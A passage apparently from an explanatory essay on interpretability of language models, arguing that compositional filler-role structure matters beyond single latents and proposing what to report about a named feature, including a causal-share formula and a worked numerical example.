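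This account is compatible with linear directions, because each pairing of a filler with a role still adds a fixed vector to the total. But it changes what researchers need to explain. One experiment on lists used 300 nouns and 12 roles. A dictionary with a latent for every pairing would need 3,600 latents, while the formula needs 312 vectors and a rule for combining them. When McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some pairings, it still predicted them much better than it could have if each pairing had an unrelated vector. Even a full list of perfectly specific latents, such as one for "dogs as object", would therefore leave out the rule that connects them.

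### What to report about a named feature

Arguments such as the one over the Golden Gate Bridge latent are hard to settle when a name comes with only a few strong examples. Anyone who names a unit should also state:

- **Activation range:** the unit's maximum on a stated dataset and how many of its firings fall at each level.
- **Specificity by level:** its value at each level of activation, including the weakest.
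- **Sensitivity:** its value at a stated cut-off. The examples of the concept should come from an independent source, because examples chosen by the unit's own firing can't reveal its misses.
- **Causal share:** how much of the unit's effect on the output comes from strong firings on the concept.

If *e*(*x*) is the change in the model's loss when researchers ablate the unit on token *x*, *C* is the set of tokens with the concept and *τ* is the cut-off for strong firing, the causal share is

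$$\frac{\sum_{x\in C,\; a(x)>\tau}|e(x)|}{\sum_x |e(x)|}$$

The report should state whether ablation used zero or an average value, and whether the effects mostly helped or harmed the model, since absolute values don't show which.

For the invented unit from the first section, suppose the concept occurs 80 times in the dataset and the unit fires strongly on 50 of them, and that ablation changes the loss by 0.2 on each of the 50 strong firings and by 0.01 on each of the 950 weak ones. With a cut-off of 1, the unit has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 62.5%. Its causal share is 10/19.5, or about 51%, so the name fits every strong firing but accounts for only about half of the unit's effect on the loss.

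Claims about a whole dictionary should also come with the scores from a random baseline and an average score weighted by how often each latent fires. Smith and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which the unweighted average would be excellent because almost every latent responds to one particular two-word phrase, even though a small group of uninterpretable latents does nearly all the reconstruction.
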